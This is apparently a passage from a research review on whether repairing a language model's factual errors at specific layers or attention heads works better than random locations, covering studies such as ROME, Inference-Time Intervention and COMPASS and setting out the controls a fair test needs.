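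An edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact, because the hidden state is a running sum of what the layers add. Suppose the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 together add 4 units in a direction that favours "Seattle". An edit at layer 6 that adds 10 units favouring "Paris" can still change the answer, because its contribution stays in the sum. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact but only some happen to do so. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact, so the surprise was that edits also worked far outside the middle range.

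These edits mostly replaced a right answer with a false one, and none started from a hallucination. The researcher supplied each new answer. ROME could equally replace a wrong "Portland" with "Seattle", but the researcher would have to know that "Seattle" was right. A successful correction adds the fact but doesn't show why the model lacked it or failed to use it.

### Better ways to choose a layer

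Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, estimated how much editing improves when the layer is chosen separately for each fact. Using R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME, they edited every fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, the single layer reached a rewrite accuracy of 0.987, against 1.000 for the best layer per fact. On WikiBio, a set of biographies, the figures were 0.826 and 0.890. A localisation method that picked the ideal layer for every fact would therefore add little on CounterFact and a moderate amount on WikiBio.

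The choice of fixed layer still matters. In GPT-2 XL, editing random layers gave an accuracy of 0.59 on rephrased versions of short factual questions, while editing a layer chosen by a gradient-based method gave 0.82. Layers chosen by causal tracing did better than random ones but usually worse than those chosen by the gradient method. Causal tracing seems to be a rough guide to which part of a model to edit, but not to which layer suits a given fact.

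In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) offer the main defence of localisation. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and they found that edits based on it often did no better than training the whole model. They argue that tracing tends to pick out components that extract an answer for output, and that edits should instead target the MLPs that look up the fact.

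One experiment changed the sports that models associated with 16 or 64 athletes. It located the lookup layers by training probes to read an athlete's sport and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. It then fine-tuned only those layers and compared the result with edits to traced components, random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model.

The lookup edits carried over much better to multiple-choice questions, where the model chose the new sport more than 40 percentage points more often. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes, to see whether the old answers for the other half came back. Up to 63% of them returned after edits based on tracing, but only about 20% after lookup edits. The choice of layers mattered less when the task was to change every basketball player's sport to golf, for example.

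This is good evidence that the location of an edit can affect how thoroughly it replaces a fact, even when it hardly affects the result on the edited prompt. However, the researchers chose the lookup layers by hand and needed a different procedure for CounterFact than for the sports task, so the method is harder than causal tracing to apply to a new error.

Nobody knows the true location of ordinary facts in a model, so in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created facts with known locations. They trained models on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group could change only its own 5% of weights, chosen at random from most of the model's weights. Existing methods for removing the details mostly changed other weights. When the size of a method's changes was used to distinguish the right weights from the wrong ones, the best method had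 an AUROC of 0.515, where chance is 0.5. A simple method that was given the right weights removed email addresses about as well as the best existing method and did less damage to other abilities. The addresses were also less likely to resurface after further training. For numbers such as phone numbers, the simple method was no better than the best existing method at preventing resurfacing.

Knowing where an error arises can help if it arises in a specific part of the model. Facts that a model learns in ordinary training may be spread more widely. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for removing knowledge from language models, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions worked as well as changing the regions that localization had identified.

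### Shifting attention heads during a run

A researcher can also leave the weights alone and change the hidden states while the model writes. The best-known method of this kind chooses its location with probes. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, gave LLaMA-7B questions from TruthfulQA with true and false answers, and trained a probe on the output of each of its 1,024 attention heads. The best probe was 83.3% accurate, while many others were close to guessing. They selected the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each one's output at every step of the answer:

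$$x_h' = x_h + \alpha\,\sigma_h\,\theta_h$$

Here $x_h$ is the head's output, $\theta_h$ is a direction of length 1 that points towards true answers, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction. The strength $\alpha$ is 15. If $\sigma_h$ is 0.2, the shift is 3.0, far outside the output's usual range.

The difference between the average outputs for true and false answers worked better as a direction than the probe's weights. The main score, which multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, was 30.5% for the unchanged model, 31.2% with random directions, 34.8% with the probes' directions and 42.3% with the difference between averages. Shifting all the heads gave only 35.4%. For Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

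Li and colleagues' striking 2023 results suggest that a few heads control truthfulness but do not establish it, because they compared the heads they selected with all heads, not with an equal number of random ones. The gain also came partly from caution, since TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful, and stronger shifts produced more such replies. For Vicuna, another model based on LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, while the combined scores imply that the share of informative answers fell from about 93% to 84%.

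### Selected heads and random heads

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, ran the missing control by comparing the 16 heads in Alpaca with the most accurate probes against 16 different random sets of 16 heads. Shifting the activations of the selected heads worked far better ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and most random sets had no noticeable effect.

That comparison favours the selected heads, because the same outputs determine both which heads to shift and in which direction. If a probe can barely separate true from false answers at a head, the estimated direction there is mostly noise. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. These edits worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model at the selected heads, and often just as well at the random heads. They also tested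 24 random heads one at a time and found that five matched full fine-tuning, though none of the five had an accurate probe.

The experiment shows that a successful edit is poor evidence that the selected heads play a part in truthful answers. It doesn't rule out that they do, because a trained edit can add behaviour that the head didn't previously contribute to. The selected heads did keep a small advantage when the model ranked given answers instead of writing new ones. *REAL* (2025) also reports gains on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores from a different way of selecting heads.

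More recent studies mostly concern tasks other than factual recall, but they suggest that heads chosen for their effect on the output are better targets than heads chosen by probe. Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) tested both on mathematics in *COMPASS*. Shifting the heads with the most accurate probes lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one benchmark from 40.8% to 23.6%, and Qwen3-4B's from 53.8% to 30.6%. They then shifted heads chosen because the shift would favour the words that usually begin correct answers. This raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 16 percentage points over three models, while shifting random heads gave no reliable benefit.

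The gain is real, but it is doubtful that the shift corrects the errors where they arose. The prompts asked for a short answer without explanation, and correct replies tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total". The shift made the models write out a few steps before answering, which would help with many arithmetic errors wherever they arose in the network.

Two further studies support choosing locations by their effects. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026), applying the same direction to heads chosen by causal effect reduced insecure code more than applying it to heads chosen by probe accuracy. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) found that changing causally chosen heads in models that answer questions about images improved their answers about directions such as left and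 right, while changing the same number of random heads did not. By contrast, *ChainSearch* (2026) selected heads by how well their outputs separated right from wrong reasoning in an artificial search task, and found no consistent advantage over random heads.

Jiang and colleagues' driving heads, chosen by effect, and Cavus and colleagues' neurons, chosen by probe, fit the same pattern.

### What a fair test needs

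A test of a localised repair should start from the model's own wrong answers, and it needs a control location. Without one, a researcher can't tell whether the repair worked because of its location or because of its training signal. Yu and colleagues, for example, reported gains from fine-tuning but did not test the same signals at other layers. The control should change the same number of heads or weights as the repair, and the researcher should repeat it with several random choices of location. For layers, one fixed layer for all questions is a harder control to beat than a random layer.

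The strength of the repair should also be tuned separately for the control, because a strength that suits the selected heads may be too weak or too strong for random ones. *ChainSearch* tuned the two separately, whereas the study of directions in images used the same strength for both. If the repair removes a component, a lack of effect is weaker evidence, because later layers may compensate.

Test questions should include phrasings that were not used in the repair. Close paraphrases may not be enough, since Guo and colleagues found much larger differences between locations when they switched to multiple choice. Questions that ask for the fact in reverse are harder still. After ROME edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris, a prompt that asks for Seattle's iconic landmark needs a separate edit.

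Testing unrelated facts shows whether a repair has damaged anything else, but only if those facts are close enough to the repaired one to be at risk. On a benchmark that drew its unrelated questions from a wide range of subjects, fine-tuning one layer of GPT-2 XL barely changed accuracy, from 24.2% to 23.2%. On CounterFact's neighbouring subjects, the score fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. A well-chosen location can also be riskier than a random one. In the study of directions in images, the selected heads seemed to affect general question answering more than the random heads did.

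Finally, the researcher has to check whether the model has simply begun to refuse. Suppose two repairs give these results on 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused | Right, of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |
| Repair A | 50 | 20 | 30 | 71% |
| Repair B | 65 | 30 | 5 | 68% |

Repair A reduces the number of wrong answers and raises accuracy on the questions the model answers, but the model gets no more questions right than before. It might still be useful where wrong answers do serious harm. Repair B is more promising as a test of whether the researcher found the source of the errors, but its 15 extra right answers could reflect 15 corrections and no new mistakes, or 25 corrections and 10 new mistakes. The researcher could distinguish these cases by reporting the number of corrections and the number of new mistakes.
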